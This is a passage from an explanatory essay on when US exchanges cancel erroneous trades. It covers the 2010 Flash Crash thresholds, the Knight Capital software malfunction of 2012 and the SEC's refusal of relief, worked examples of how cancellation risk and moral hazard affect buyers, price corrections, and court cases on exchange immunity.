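The CFTC and SEC staffs called the 60% threshold "relatively high" and said that exchanges typically used 10% to 20% for errors in one or a few securities. Those usual thresholds would have worked badly that afternoon because the main share indices had themselves dropped more than 5% within minutes, so a price 10% below the 2:40 level could easily have resulted from real selling. By the staffs' figures, a 10% threshold would have caught about 115,000 trades, roughly seven times as many as the 60% threshold did. Many of the buyers in those trades had probably helped to stop the fall. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, raised with Moon the problem of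 buyers who had already resold their shares. Traders' fear of being caught this way became one of the main arguments against cancelling any trades.

Angel also thought that reversing too many trades would reward investors for their own bad decisions. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss from their mistakes. An investor can avoid selling at a cent by attaching a limit price to a stop-loss order, but has less reason to do so if the exchange will cancel any bad sale. Noll (2010) told the Senate two weeks after the crash that Nasdaq wanted cancellations handled so as to "maximize consistency and rationalize moral hazard". These arguments favour a high threshold, but they would support 40% or 50% about as well as 60%. They also fit poorly with the cancellations the exchanges made, because the sellers who got their stock back were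 those who had sent the most careless orders and received a cent a share.

The announcements came late in the day, although the disputed period had ended at 3:00. When firms later complained about officials' freedom to choose a reference price, BATS told the SEC that picking 2:40 had "nothing to do" with the delay. The exchanges had spent the time settling the percentage. Until they finished, traders could not tell which of their trades were final. All 115,000 trades beyond the old 10% guideline were in doubt, though most were not cancelled.

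### Fixed thresholds, and the argument over discretion

The exchanges and FINRA proposed new rules for cancelling trades in June. Schapiro said in a statement quoted by Investment Executive that clear standards would provide "certainty in advance". The SEC approved the rules on 10 September 2010 as a trial due to end that December. In its order, the SEC criticised the process used on 6 May as not clear or transparent enough, and cited reports that this had added to investors' confusion.

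The reform fixed the thresholds for large events at 10% or 30% and required exchanges to act without waiting for a complaint. It also removed a clause that had let officials cancel trades outside the usual guidelines because of "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances".

For stocks with a trading pause, exchanges would apply the narrower thresholds of 3%, 5% or 10% to trades executed before the pause took effect. Procter & Gamble was in the S&P 500, so it already had a pause by September. In a repeat of the crash, the pause should have stopped its fall well above $39.37. The 30% threshold mattered more for the many stocks and funds that didn't yet have a pause.

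BlackRock and CSS objected to officials' freedom over the reference price and, in the largest events, over the period under review. BATS replied that its proposal could not give "100% advanced certainty" in every case but was a significant improvement. It added that officials could now consider additional factors, such as news, only in incidents involving fewer than five securities and only for stocks without a trading pause.

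BATS was right that the reform removed the decision that had caused the delay in May. But the choice of reference price could still determine who bore the loss. Suppose a stock without a trading pause falls from $61.65 to $39.37 in a few minutes, as Procter & Gamble did, during an event involving 20 or more securities. If officials use the price from before the fall, the 30% cut-off is about $43.15 and a sale at the low is cancelled. If they use a price of $55 from partway through the fall, the cut-off is $38.50 and the same sale stands, as it would with any reference price below about $56.24. The rule required the exchanges to consult one another and act consistently, so the sale would be treated the same way on every exchange, but the seller could not work out in advance whether it would be cancelled.

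The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, warned that traders could exploit the fixed numbers. By deliberately causing an erroneous trade in one more stock, a trader could push an event into the higher threshold, raising the margin for every stock involved from 10% to 30%. The SEC replied that it would pursue illegal manipulation and watch for signs of it during the trial period.

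Four firms, including BlackRock and Knight Capital, wanted exchanges to correct the price of an erroneous trade and let it stand. They worried that a cancellation could suddenly remove one half of a hedged position. Correcting prices would also have reduced the difference in treatment between trades just above and just below the 60% cutoff, but officials would have had to choose the corrected price, a power that NYSE Arca had given up the year before. The asset manager Wellington wanted exchanges to prevent erroneous trades and to cancel them only in extraordinary circumstances. The trading firm GETCO argued that price limits like those in futures markets would nearly eliminate the problem. The SEC said it would keep working on such ideas but didn't want to delay what it called "a productive first step".

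A less noticed change clarified when exchanges could use their limited freedom to depart from the numerical guidelines after a system failure. This freedom applied only to failures of the exchange's own systems, not to failures at firms that used them. If a broker's software malfunctioned and bought millions of shares at prices near the market, the broker could not rely on the malfunction to have the trades cancelled.

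## Why did Knight Capital have to keep almost all its mistaken trades in 2012?

Knight Capital's software malfunctioned in this way on the morning of 1 August 2012. It bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had ordered, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) cancelled trades in only six securities. Knight had to keep the rest because the rules allowed a trade to be cancelled only if its price was far enough from the market price. Knight's error was in the number of shares, and nearly all of its prices were too close to the market to qualify.

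Knight was a market maker that also handled orders for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against it. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings, which trace the malfunction to a decision made in 2003.

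### A missed server and some forgotten code

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders based on the shares available at each exchange. An order to buy 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100. SMARS had to count the shares it had already bought so that it would stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled.

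Until 2003 Knight used a SMARS function called Power Peg, which had such a counter. It then stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, the old code would send child orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

Then NYSE created a programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Reusing the flag was safe only if no server still held the old code.

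On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code on eight servers, a few at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Knight had one more chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 automatic emails to a group of Knight staff, naming SMARS and giving the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

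Seven servers processed the morning's orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That averages roughly 19,000 trades per order, 1,500 trades a second and 100 shares per trade. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, so it would have to buy them back.

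### How Knight failed to stop it, and who did

NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*). A Wall Street Journal passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) puts a call from NYSE at about 9:35. Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to find which of their systems was at fault. NYSE called several times before it decided to shut the firm off.

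Meanwhile, Knight's technology staff made things worse when, in one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too. The SEC did not say when this happened, but it may help explain why trading kept growing. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that NYSE volume was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Volume peaked at about six times the average at 9:58, then fell sharply and was nearly normal by 10:15.

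It is not entirely clear who ended the episode. The Journal's sources said NYSE made the decision, while the SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending orders. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its staff tried to diagnose this one while it was still trading.

Knight had limits that might have stopped the orders, but it had not connected those limits to the software that sent the orders. The mistaken positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit and grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

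The firm also capped the limit price on an order at 9.5% from the best quotation in the market, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were. Even if it had applied, SMARS could have bought any number of shares as long as the price stayed within the cap.

### Six securities out of about 150

NYSE first said it was reviewing trades in about 140 stocks. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012) put the number at 148, and the SEC later counted 154 in which Knight had traded. All three figures were far above 20, the number of securities at which the 30% threshold applied. That threshold came from the September 2010 reform and was still on trial. An SEC notice dated 1 August 2012, the day of Knight's mistaken trades, extended NYSE's version of the trial until February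 2013.

NYSE told traders that afternoon that it would cancel trades in six securities made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices 30% or more above or below that day's opening price, according to WGBH (2012). Mondo Visione, a financial news service, published the cut-off prices for each security. Dividing an upper cut-off by 1.3, or a lower one by 0.7, gives the opening price that NYSE must have used.

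| Security | Cancelled if the price was | Implied opening price |
|---|---|---|
| Wizzard Software | $4.68 or more | $3.60 |
| China Cord Blood | $3.22 or more | about $2.48 |
| American Reprographics | $5.71 or more | about $4.39 |
| Quicksilver Resources | $5.91 or more | about $4.55 |
| E-House (China) | $3.30 or less | about $4.71 |
| Reaves Utility Income Fund (apparently rights to buy its shares) | $0.0497 or less | about $0.07 |

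NYSE's cut-off for Wizzard was $4.68, exactly 30 per cent above the stock's opening price of $3.60. If NYSE had measured from the previous evening's close of $3.50, the cut-off would have been $4.55. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak report in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that Wizzard rose as high as $14.76, more than four times its opening price. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at that price overpaid by $11,160 relative to the opening price and had the trade cancelled, while someone who bought 1,000 at $4.67 overpaid by $1,070 and had to keep them.

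Comparing trades with the opening price helped whoever had bought Wizzard at its highest price. Knight's software traded in tiny amounts, so it probably moved prices in small steps, and few trades would have been far from the price of the sale just before them.

All six securities opened below $5. Knight's orders probably moved small companies' shares further because fewer other people were trading them. The same software could make many unwanted trades in larger companies' shares without moving their prices by nearly 30%.

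Rexrode (2012) reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* that Harley-Davidson fell 12%, from $43.23 to $37.84, and Abercrombie & Fitch rose 9%, from $33.80 to $36.75. NYSE cancelled no trades in either stock. These changes are measured from the previous day's close, and the opening prices may have been different. But Harley would have had to open at about $54 for a sale at $37.84 to be 30% below the opening price, and Abercrombie at about $28 for a purchase at $36.75 to be 30% above it.

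Both companies' shares cost between $25 and $50, and the threshold for an isolated error in that price range was 5%. If Knight's software had gone wrong in only these two stocks, officials could have cancelled the worst trades, provided they measured from a price before the move began. Because it went wrong in about 150 stocks, the threshold was 30%.

Trading pauses made little difference to the cancellations. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak named five stocks that were paused that morning, and only one of them, China Cord Blood, was among the six securities with cancelled trades. Financial Advisor's *Knight market making unit had technical issue in early swings* counted at least six paused stocks, including Trinity Industries, which rose 17%, and Kronos Worldwide, which rose 19%. A pause brought narrower thresholds for cancelling trades, but these covered only trades that slipped through while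 the pause was taking effect. The pauses also did not operate at the very start of the trading day.

Lowering the threshold to 10% would have helped Knight only with the most extreme trades in a few dozen stocks. The SEC found 75 stocks in which Knight made up more than a fifth of the trading and the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of these, Knight did more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight lost about $461 million on positions of $6.65 billion. A loss of about 7% was ruinous on that scale, but on any single trade it looks like an ordinary bad price.

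NYSE's decision also covered every trade beyond the cut-offs, whoever had made it, so it must have helped some investors who had nothing to do with Knight and had bought Wizzard at the wrong moment.

### Why Knight's own malfunction did not count

The 2010 rules let exchanges depart from the thresholds only if their own systems had failed, and NYSE said its systems and trading pauses had worked normally. In an event on this scale, officials also could not treat Knight's malfunction as an additional factor when deciding whether to cancel trades.

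This follows from the SEC's view of what cancelling is for. When it approved the 2010 rules, the SEC described cancelling a trade as an extreme step. Exchanges had traditionally taken it only when the price was so far from the market that both parties "should have been on notice" of a possible error. Someone who bought Harley-Davidson shares from Knight at 5% below the opening price had no such warning, because shares often move that much and the buyer could not see that the seller was a malfunctioning program.

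In 2013, a year after Knight's accident, a configuration error at the investment bank Goldman Sachs turned conditional options orders into live ones, all priced at $1. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market opening. According to the SEC, the options exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of these trades under their own rules. Goldman's software was as much at fault as Knight's, but a price of $1 was often clearly wrong, and the exchanges had a rule for trades at such prices.

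### The request and the refusal

Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have released it from more of its trades, and the SEC refused. An Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News (2012) dated the request to the weekend of 4 and 5 August and credited the story to the Wall Street Journal. *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), a blog post by the advocacy group Better Markets, also relied on the Journal for its account of the refusal.

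The date is puzzling because Knight had announced on Thursday 2 August that it had "traded out of its entire erroneous trade position", as quoted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). Trades took three business days to settle in 2012, so an exchange could in principle still have voided the 1 August trades over the weekend, before they were due to settle on Monday 6 August. But Knight would then have been in the position of the buyer at $12 who had already resold. The request would have made much more sense on Wednesday 1 August, and Knight may well have first made it then.

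Mary Schapiro, still the SEC's chairman, gave her reason at a securities industry meeting later that year. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, she said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes through the markets, and that the firm needed to be able to bear those costs itself. She thought the important message was that the rules on breaking trades would stand and the SEC would not go beyond them, and she had no concrete plan to change them.

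In her August statement, summarised in the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012), she called the incident "unacceptable" and argued that clear rules on which trades the exchanges could break had given the market certainty. After the Flash Crash, traders had waited for hours while officials agreed on a percentage. This time NYSE announced its decision by mid-afternoon, using a number that everyone could have looked up that morning.

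Cancelling Knight's trades would have passed the loss to the people who had traded with it, not to the market as a whole, so "socialize" was not quite the right word. But Knight had made more than 4 million trades, nearly 200 times as many as the exchanges cancelled after the Flash Crash, so its counterparties must have included a large share of everyone trading those stocks that morning.

Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, said he respected the SEC's decision but would have liked more flexibility, since "by any definition this was an error". At a conference in September, he said there was no reason to put a firm at risk because "some knucklehead or series of knuckleheads" there had made a big mistake. "If it was an error, you should be able to fix an error," he added, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches*. Fox Business'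 *Knight CEO* reported his complaint that SEC rules had left NYSE "hamstrung" as the orders piled up.

Joyce had a better case for cancelling Knight's trades than it might seem. Investigators found no mistyped order behind the Flash Crash, yet the exchanges cancelled trades for investors whose market orders had worked as designed. Knight could identify the server, the code and the date on which a technician failed to update that server. If the rules are meant to correct errors, it seems odd that they helped those investors but left Knight with almost all its trades.

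Refusing help was also risky. According to the Journal passage that Better Markets quoted, regulators were more worried by Knight's loss than by the Flash Crash, because it threatened a central firm in the market. The refusal looks wiser in hindsight because private investors rescued Knight within days. If they hadn't, the SEC might have had to explain why it let a firm that handled a tenth of US share trading collapse over a copying mistake.

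Even so, the SEC was right to refuse. If one party's malfunction were enough to cancel a trade, nobody could rely on a purchase at a normal price without knowing whether the seller's software was working. A firm would also have good reason to delay reporting its own fault until it knew whether the trades had made money, since it would be unlikely to ask to cancel profitable ones. And Joyce was asking for an exception after the trades had happened, when everyone knew which firm would benefit.

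Knight's comment letter of 27 July 2010, from its general counsel, Leonard Amoruso, had asked for principles instead of fixed numbers and for corrected prices instead of cancellations. Adopting these proposals might not have saved Knight in 2012. Knight wanted principles mainly for cases involving thinly traded stocks or important news, and a runaway program involves neither. Correcting prices to match the market would have changed little for trades already near the market price, and Knight would still have had billions of dollars of shares to get rid of.

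Knight had also helped to argue for predictable rules for cancelling trades. In September 2010 the SEC wrote that the lack of clear guidelines had added to investors' confusion on 6 May, citing a written statement by Knight's Amoruso.

### The loss, the rescue and the penalty

On 2 August, Knight first estimated its loss at about $440 million before tax, or nearly $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. Its revenue for the whole previous quarter had been $289 million.

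Part of that loss came from selling quickly. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's accumulated shares at a discount, though Silver-Greenberg and colleagues did not report its size. Holding the positions for better prices would have required capital Knight did not have, and prices might have moved further against it.

The reported loss later rose. Financial Planning gave it as $457.6 million, and in October Knight Capital reported $461.1 million, including "subsequent related costs". *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported a loss of $764.3 million for the quarter. That is correct as an accounting figure but easy to misread, because it included a $143 million write-down and a $373.4 million non-cash entry that reflected the generous terms of the rescue.

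Knight needed that rescue within days. Its shares fell from $10.33 on the day before the malfunction to $2.58 two days later, and customers including Vanguard stopped sending it orders. On 5 August it turned down a $500 million loan from the hedge fund Citadel, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight in good standing with clearinghouses, Joyce says*. The next day it took $400 million from six firms, including Jefferies, Blackstone and the trading firm GETCO. The investors received stock that they could convert into 73% of the company, at an effective price of $1.50 a share. Knight would normally have needed its shareholders' approval for a sale that large, but NYSE's rules allowed an exception because the firm's survival was at stake. Knight stopped being an independent business in July 2013, when its parent company combined with GETCO.

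Knight's shareholders therefore bore most of the cost, as Schapiro had wanted. Neither they nor the people on the other side of Knight's trades had written the code, but the shareholders owned the firm that had.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the Market Access Rule, which it had adopted in 2010 to make brokers control the orders they send to exchanges. The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rules on short selling. A firm must normally have reason to believe that it can borrow shares before it sells them short, and Knight had not checked this for its unintended short sales.

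The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. It also criticised Knight's response to an accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce real quotations and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send unintended orders.

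## Who gains and who loses when trades are cancelled?

Cancelling a trade moves money from one party to the other. If a fund mistakenly sells 1,000 shares at $12 and the stock returns to $20, cancelling the sale leaves the fund $8,000 better off and costs the buyer an $8,000 profit. The buyer can lose more than that if it has already made other trades that depended on this one. Firms that fear such losses may stop buying when prices are falling and sellers most need buyers.

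### When cancelling does little harm

A trade's price usually carries some information, because someone has risked money on a view of what the shares are worth. The one-cent sales of Accenture on 6 May 2010 carried none, since the stock was also trading above $30. Cancelling them removed a false signal from the public record. The buyers lost a profit they had little reason to count on, because a price that far from the market was a warning of an error.

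Many of those buyers were market makers who had posted stub quotes. Because they had not been trying to steady the market, losing a windfall gave them no reason to help less in the next crash.

The argument weakens as the price gets closer to normal. Someone who buys at 10% or 20% below the last price in a falling market may be the only person willing to buy, and risks the price falling further.

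### A hedge with one half missing

Such buyers are often liquidity providers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell so that others can trade immediately. They try to earn small profits on many trades without betting on the direction of the market, so they hedge by taking a second position that should gain if the first loses.

Suppose a stock falls from $50 to $45 while a fund that holds similar companies falls from $48 to $45. A firm buys 1,000 shares of the stock at $45. To protect itself against a further fall in the market, it sells short 1,000 shares of the fund, also at $45. Both prices then recover fully. The firm has made $5,000 on the stock and lost $3,000 on the fund, for a net profit of $2,000.

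Half an hour later, the exchange cancels the stock purchase because its price was 10% below the earlier one. The $5,000 gain disappears, but the fund sale stands because its price was normal, so the firm now has a $3,000 loss. Until it buys back the fund shares, it will lose another $1,000 for every dollar the fund's price rises.

If the market had kept falling, the leftover hedge would have made money instead. But in an isolated case the seller decides whether to complain, and would rather let the sale stand if the shares have kept falling. The firm is therefore most likely to face a cancellation after the market has recovered and its hedge has lost money.

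Uncertainty about whether trades will be cancelled does harm even before the exchange decides. In comments summarised by the SEC in 2010, the trading firm GETCO warned that some firms would trade less until they knew what they owned, and that others might hedge against positions they turned out not to have, which could make prices swing further.

A firm that hears early about a review also has an advantage, because it can buy back the fund before other firms in the same position push up the price. The brokerage Newedge therefore wanted rules requiring exchanges to announce reviews quickly and without favouring anyone. BATS replied that it already emailed its members about significant reviews and did not want to send a notice for every review.

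Whoever bought the fund shares gained the $3,000 that the firm lost. The loss to the market as a whole comes from what the firm does next time.

### How likely a cancellation must be to stop the firm from buying

Let *d* be the firm's gain per share if the trade stands, *h* its loss per share on the leftover hedge if the exchange cancels, and *q* the probability of cancellation. Buying is worthwhile on average only if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

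(1 − *q*)*d* > *qh*, which is the same as *q* < *d* / (*d* + *h*).

Here *d* is $2 and *h* is $3, so *q* must be below 2/5, or 40%. At a 20% risk of cancellation, the firm expects to earn $1 a share, half what it would earn with no risk. At 60%, it expects to lose $1 a share.

A buyer who faces more risk normally asks for a lower price, but here a lower price also makes cancellation more likely. With a 60% risk of cancellation, the firm would have to buy at $42.50 to break even, because it would then earn $4.50 a share if the trade stood. But $42.50 is 15% below the earlier price instead of 10%, so the risk would rise further.

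A speculator who buys without hedging and holds the shares has no leftover position after a cancellation, so *h* is zero and the only loss is a missed profit. Firms that hedge, or that resell quickly as the buyer at $12 did, have more to lose, so the risk of cancellation falls most heavily on firms that try to keep their other risks small.

The formula also treats each trade separately, as though a firm could make up on some trades what it lost on others. But in a large event, one decision by the exchanges can cover all of them. A firm that had bought 300 falling stocks and hedged them might have every purchase cancelled and still hold all the hedges.

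### What firms said about 6 May 2010

The staffs' figures for that afternoon allow a rough check of the example. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about 102,000 trades took place at least 10% below the 2:40 price, and the exchanges cancelled about 14% of them. That is below the firm's limit of 40%, so it should have kept buying. The exchanges cancelled 58% of the trades at least 30% below the 2:40 price, which is above the limit, although purchases at those prices also offered larger gains. Nobody could have known these rates at the time, because the exchanges had not yet chosen the 60% threshold.

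Firms later told the regulators' staffs that they had considered this risk. As prices fell, many automated trading systems shut themselves down, and traders had to decide what to do next. According to the regulators' final report, as quoted by FOW, they asked whether the prices were real or the result of bad data. They also considered their risk limits, their losses so far and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Firms also worried that exchanges might cancel trades and leave them "inadvertently long or short on one side of the market", like the firm left with only its fund sale.

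Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, gave more weight to reasons other than cancellation for why firms pulled back from trading. Berman, an SEC adviser, described an investigation in which teams of 20 or more people interviewed trading firms for hours at a time throughout that summer. Firms said they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast, they were reaching their limits and they did not trust what they saw. Berman's summary of their reasons does not mention cancellation.

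Berman found it remarkable that buyers across the whole market could not come up with about $25 million for Procter & Gamble shares when the price was down 23%, although it rose more than 25% in the next five minutes. Fear of cancellation alone would not explain the lack of buyers. Suppose a firm had bought at $47.50 and hedged by shorting a fund that then rose by 5%. Once the stock was back at $60, the firm would have gained $12.50 a share on the stock and lost about $2.40 on the hedge. Its net gain if the trade stood (*d*) would be about $10.10, and its loss if the trade was cancelled (*h*) would be about $2.40, so it should have bought unless it put the risk of cancellation above about 80%.

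But this calculation assumes that the firm knew the stock would recover. If the firm thought the fall might be real, its expected gain was much smaller, and even a modest risk of cancellation could have kept it out. So doubt about the prices and the risk of cancellation probably both discouraged trading, with the doubt mattering more.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues took much the same view in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011). Its eight outside experts, including the economists Robert Engle, Maureen O'Hara and Joseph Stiglitz, wrote that when fast traders are uncertain, some withdraw and others sell to leave the market altogether. They thought the speed of price movements caused much of this uncertainty, and that doubt about which trades the exchanges would cancel made it worse. The committee supported the clearer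 thresholds for cancelling trades that the SEC had approved in September 2010, and wanted regulators to rely more on rules that worked in advance.

Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*, also wrote that the cancellations had worried market makers who might otherwise step in during a future crash. They attributed the cancellations to the New York Stock Exchange, although according to the regulators' staffs that exchange had cancelled no trades. They ran nine simulations of a market in which programs representing different kinds of trader traded with one another, to test limits on traders' positions, limits on prices, and periodic auctions in place of continuous trading. None of the simulations tested cancellation, so the remark about market makers is their opinion and not a finding.

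These sources show that the fear of cancellation was real, but they don't measure how many bids it removed. The firms were explaining their decisions weeks or months later, and some wanted the rules changed. Comparing trading before and after the September 2010 reform would not easily isolate the effect of the new thresholds, because the SEC approved them on the same day that it extended trading pauses to several hundred more stocks.

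### Buying just inside the threshold

A published threshold removes most of the doubt, because *q* is close to zero on one side of it and close to one on the other. Bargain hunters can also use it to decide where to bid. If the last price was $50 and the exchange cancels trades 10% or more below it, a purchase at $45.01 is final. A firm that bids at that price and waits for someone else's mistake can make almost $5 a share at the seller's expense.

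Such bids do some good, since they can stop a fall before it reaches $45. But the rule gives a firm less reason to bid $48 when it can wait at $45.01, and almost no reason to bid below $45. If a large order uses up the bids above $45, the price may fall a long way before anyone else is willing to buy.

SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, thought the 2010 rules let too many bad trades stand. Trading in a $60 stock would pause at $54, and an exchange would then cancel only trades at least 3% below that, at $52.38 or less, which is nearly 13% below the starting price. SIFMA suggested a margin of 2% or five cents, whichever was greater, which would have raised the cut-off to $52.92. The SEC kept the wider margin because it wanted exchanges to cancel only trades a meaningful distance beyond the pause price.

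### Moral hazard for the firm that made the mistake

Firms may also be less careful with the orders they send if they expect exchanges to cancel erroneous trades. Suppose a trading firm has a 1% chance each year of an error that would cost it $10 million. A safeguard that prevents the error saves the firm $100,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying at $50,000 a year. Now suppose the firm expects the exchanges to cancel enough trades to recover 80% of any loss. The safeguard then saves it only $20,000 a year, so it is no longer worth buying. The firms whose trades the exchanges cancel bear the other $80,000, and they cannot control whether the first firm installs the safeguard.

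This reasoning supports Schapiro's refusal to help Knight. But Knight is a poor example of moral hazard. The 2010 rules gave it little reason to expect a rescue, yet it did not do a double-check that would have cost almost nothing. So making firms bear their own losses does not guarantee that they will be careful.

Some firms relied on other people's safeguards in this period. *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2011) reports interviews by Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago staff with managers at five exchanges. Staff at one exchange said that some trading firms had no checks of their own on outgoing orders and depended entirely on the exchange's. Staff at another, which let market makers set their own limits, said that most set them too loosely to give any protection.

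Bad trades were also fairly routine. One exchange had one or two erroneous trades a day, and another had errors or runaway programs daily in thinly traded options. A third said it could detect a runaway program only if it moved prices significantly, so a program that slowly built up a position could escape notice.

Pressure to be fast explains these habits at least as well as the hope of cancellation does. The Chicago Fed wrote in October 2012 that checking an order before sending it can slow it down, and that high-speed firms are under great pressure to reach the exchange first. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check their customers' orders. A broker with thorough checks might therefore lose business to a careless one even if exchanges never cancelled a trade.

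### Changing the price instead

The example of the hedged firm shows why GETCO, Newedge, BlackRock and Knight wanted exchanges to correct prices instead of cancelling trades. The table gives each side's result after the stock has returned to $50 and the fund to $48.

| What the exchange does | Firm's result on the stock | Firm's result on the fund | Firm's total | Seller's gain compared with letting the trade stand |
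|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the trade stand at $45 | +$5,000 | −$3,000 | +$2,000 | $0 |
| Cancels it | $0 | −$3,000 | −$3,000 | +$5,000 |
| Changes the price to $47 | +$3,000 | −$3,000 | $0 | +$2,000 |
| Changes the price to $50 | $0 | −$3,000 | −$3,000 | +$5,000 |

The stock would have cost about $47 if it had fallen only as much as the fund. The firm breaks even at that price and profits at any lower one. A firm that could count on a corrected price of $46.50 would keep buying no matter how likely a correction was.

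If officials choose $50, the price before the fall, the firm loses $3,000, as much as it would from a cancellation, because officials have ignored the fall in the rest of the market. It still has both halves of its hedge, so later market movements should do it little further harm. Correcting prices solves the hedging problem only if officials can work out what the stock was worth at the moment of the trade, which is hardest in a crash.

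A correction can also force people into trades they would not have made. Suppose a small investor has $12,000 and bids $12 each for 1,000 shares. If the exchange changes the price to $19.90, the investor owes $19,900 despite having bid only $12,000. A cancellation would at least leave the investor with the original $12,000. Professional firms can more easily pay the difference or sell the shares, which may be why some of them supported price corrections.

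US options exchanges use both remedies, adjusting the price of some trades and cancelling others. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell shares at a set price, and firms that make markets in options routinely hedge them with the shares. Cancelling an options trade would therefore often leave a firm with an unwanted position in the stock. The exchanges estimate what the option was worth, usually from the best quotations just before the trade, and can move the price close to that value. If the new price would be worse than the limit a customer had set, they can cancel the trade instead. Adjusting the price depends on a good estimate, and an option that rarely trades may have no reliable quotation.

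Futures exchanges also protect buyers with a no-bust range, a distance from the market price within which the exchange will not cancel a trade. For the main S&P 500 futures contract, the E-mini, CME's range in 2010 was six points either way, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs. That was about half a percent of the contract's price, much narrower than the 3% to 10% used for single errors in stocks. Anyone who bought within six points of the market price knew at once that the purchase was final.

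Suppose the market price of the contract is 1,100 points, and a trader mistakenly sells one contract at 1,080. Each point is worth $50, so the buyer gains $1,000 at the seller's expense. Under Rule 588, CME can either cancel a trade outside the range or change its price. If it moves the price to 1,094, the edge of the range, the buyer keeps the contract, but the buyer's gain and the seller's loss both shrink to $300. The seller's remaining loss limits moral hazard, as the excess on an insurance policy does.

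The narrow range suits a contract that trades heavily on a single exchange, where officials can see nearly every bid and offer. Many US stocks trade far less and across a dozen exchanges, so a range of half a percent would expose ordinary trades to review.

Rule 588 also lets CME hold the trader who made the mistake responsible for losses that correcting or cancelling the trade causes others. In the hedged firm example, the seller would recover the $5,000 but could have to pay the firm's $3,000 loss on the fund. The seller would have a reason to prevent the next error, and the firm would have less reason to stop buying. But the firm would have to prove its loss, and the seller would need enough money to pay it.

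## What happened when cancellations were challenged in court?

A firm that loses money through a cancellation can also try to recover it from the exchange. US exchanges are immune from such claims when they act as regulators. In London, judges upheld an exchange's decision to cancel about $12 billion of trades that both sides had meant to make. In Singapore, judges held that a cryptocurrency platform had no right to reverse trades made at 250 times the market price. The results depended more on what the traders had agreed to beforehand than on how wrong the prices were.

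### A purchase cancelled and a sale left standing

On the morning of 5 December 2003, shares in Corinthian Colleges fell from $57.45 to $38.97 in about 12 minutes. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:58 and traced the fall to one customer's mistaken sell orders. Trading resumed at 11:55, and at about 12:30 Nasdaq announced that it was cancelling every trade made on its system during the fall, whatever the price.

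DL Capital, an investor, said it had bought shares while the price was falling and sold them at a profit after trading resumed but before the announcement. The cancellation removed only the purchase, so DL Capital had to replace the shares at a loss, like the buyer at $12. It sued Nasdaq and its chief executive, claiming Nasdaq had committed fraud by not revealing its plans sooner.

A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, threw out the claim without deciding whether DL Capital's account was true. *DL Capital Grp., LLC v. Nasdaq Stock Mkt., Inc.* (2005) reasons that exchanges do regulatory work the SEC would otherwise have to do, so fairness requires giving them the same immunity from suits for damages that the SEC has. DL Capital replied that it objected to the late announcement, not to the cancellation, but the judges considered announcing a cancellation part of the same regulatory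 work. They also refused to make an exception for fraud, because almost any trader with a grievance could "concoct some claim of fraud" to get around the immunity.

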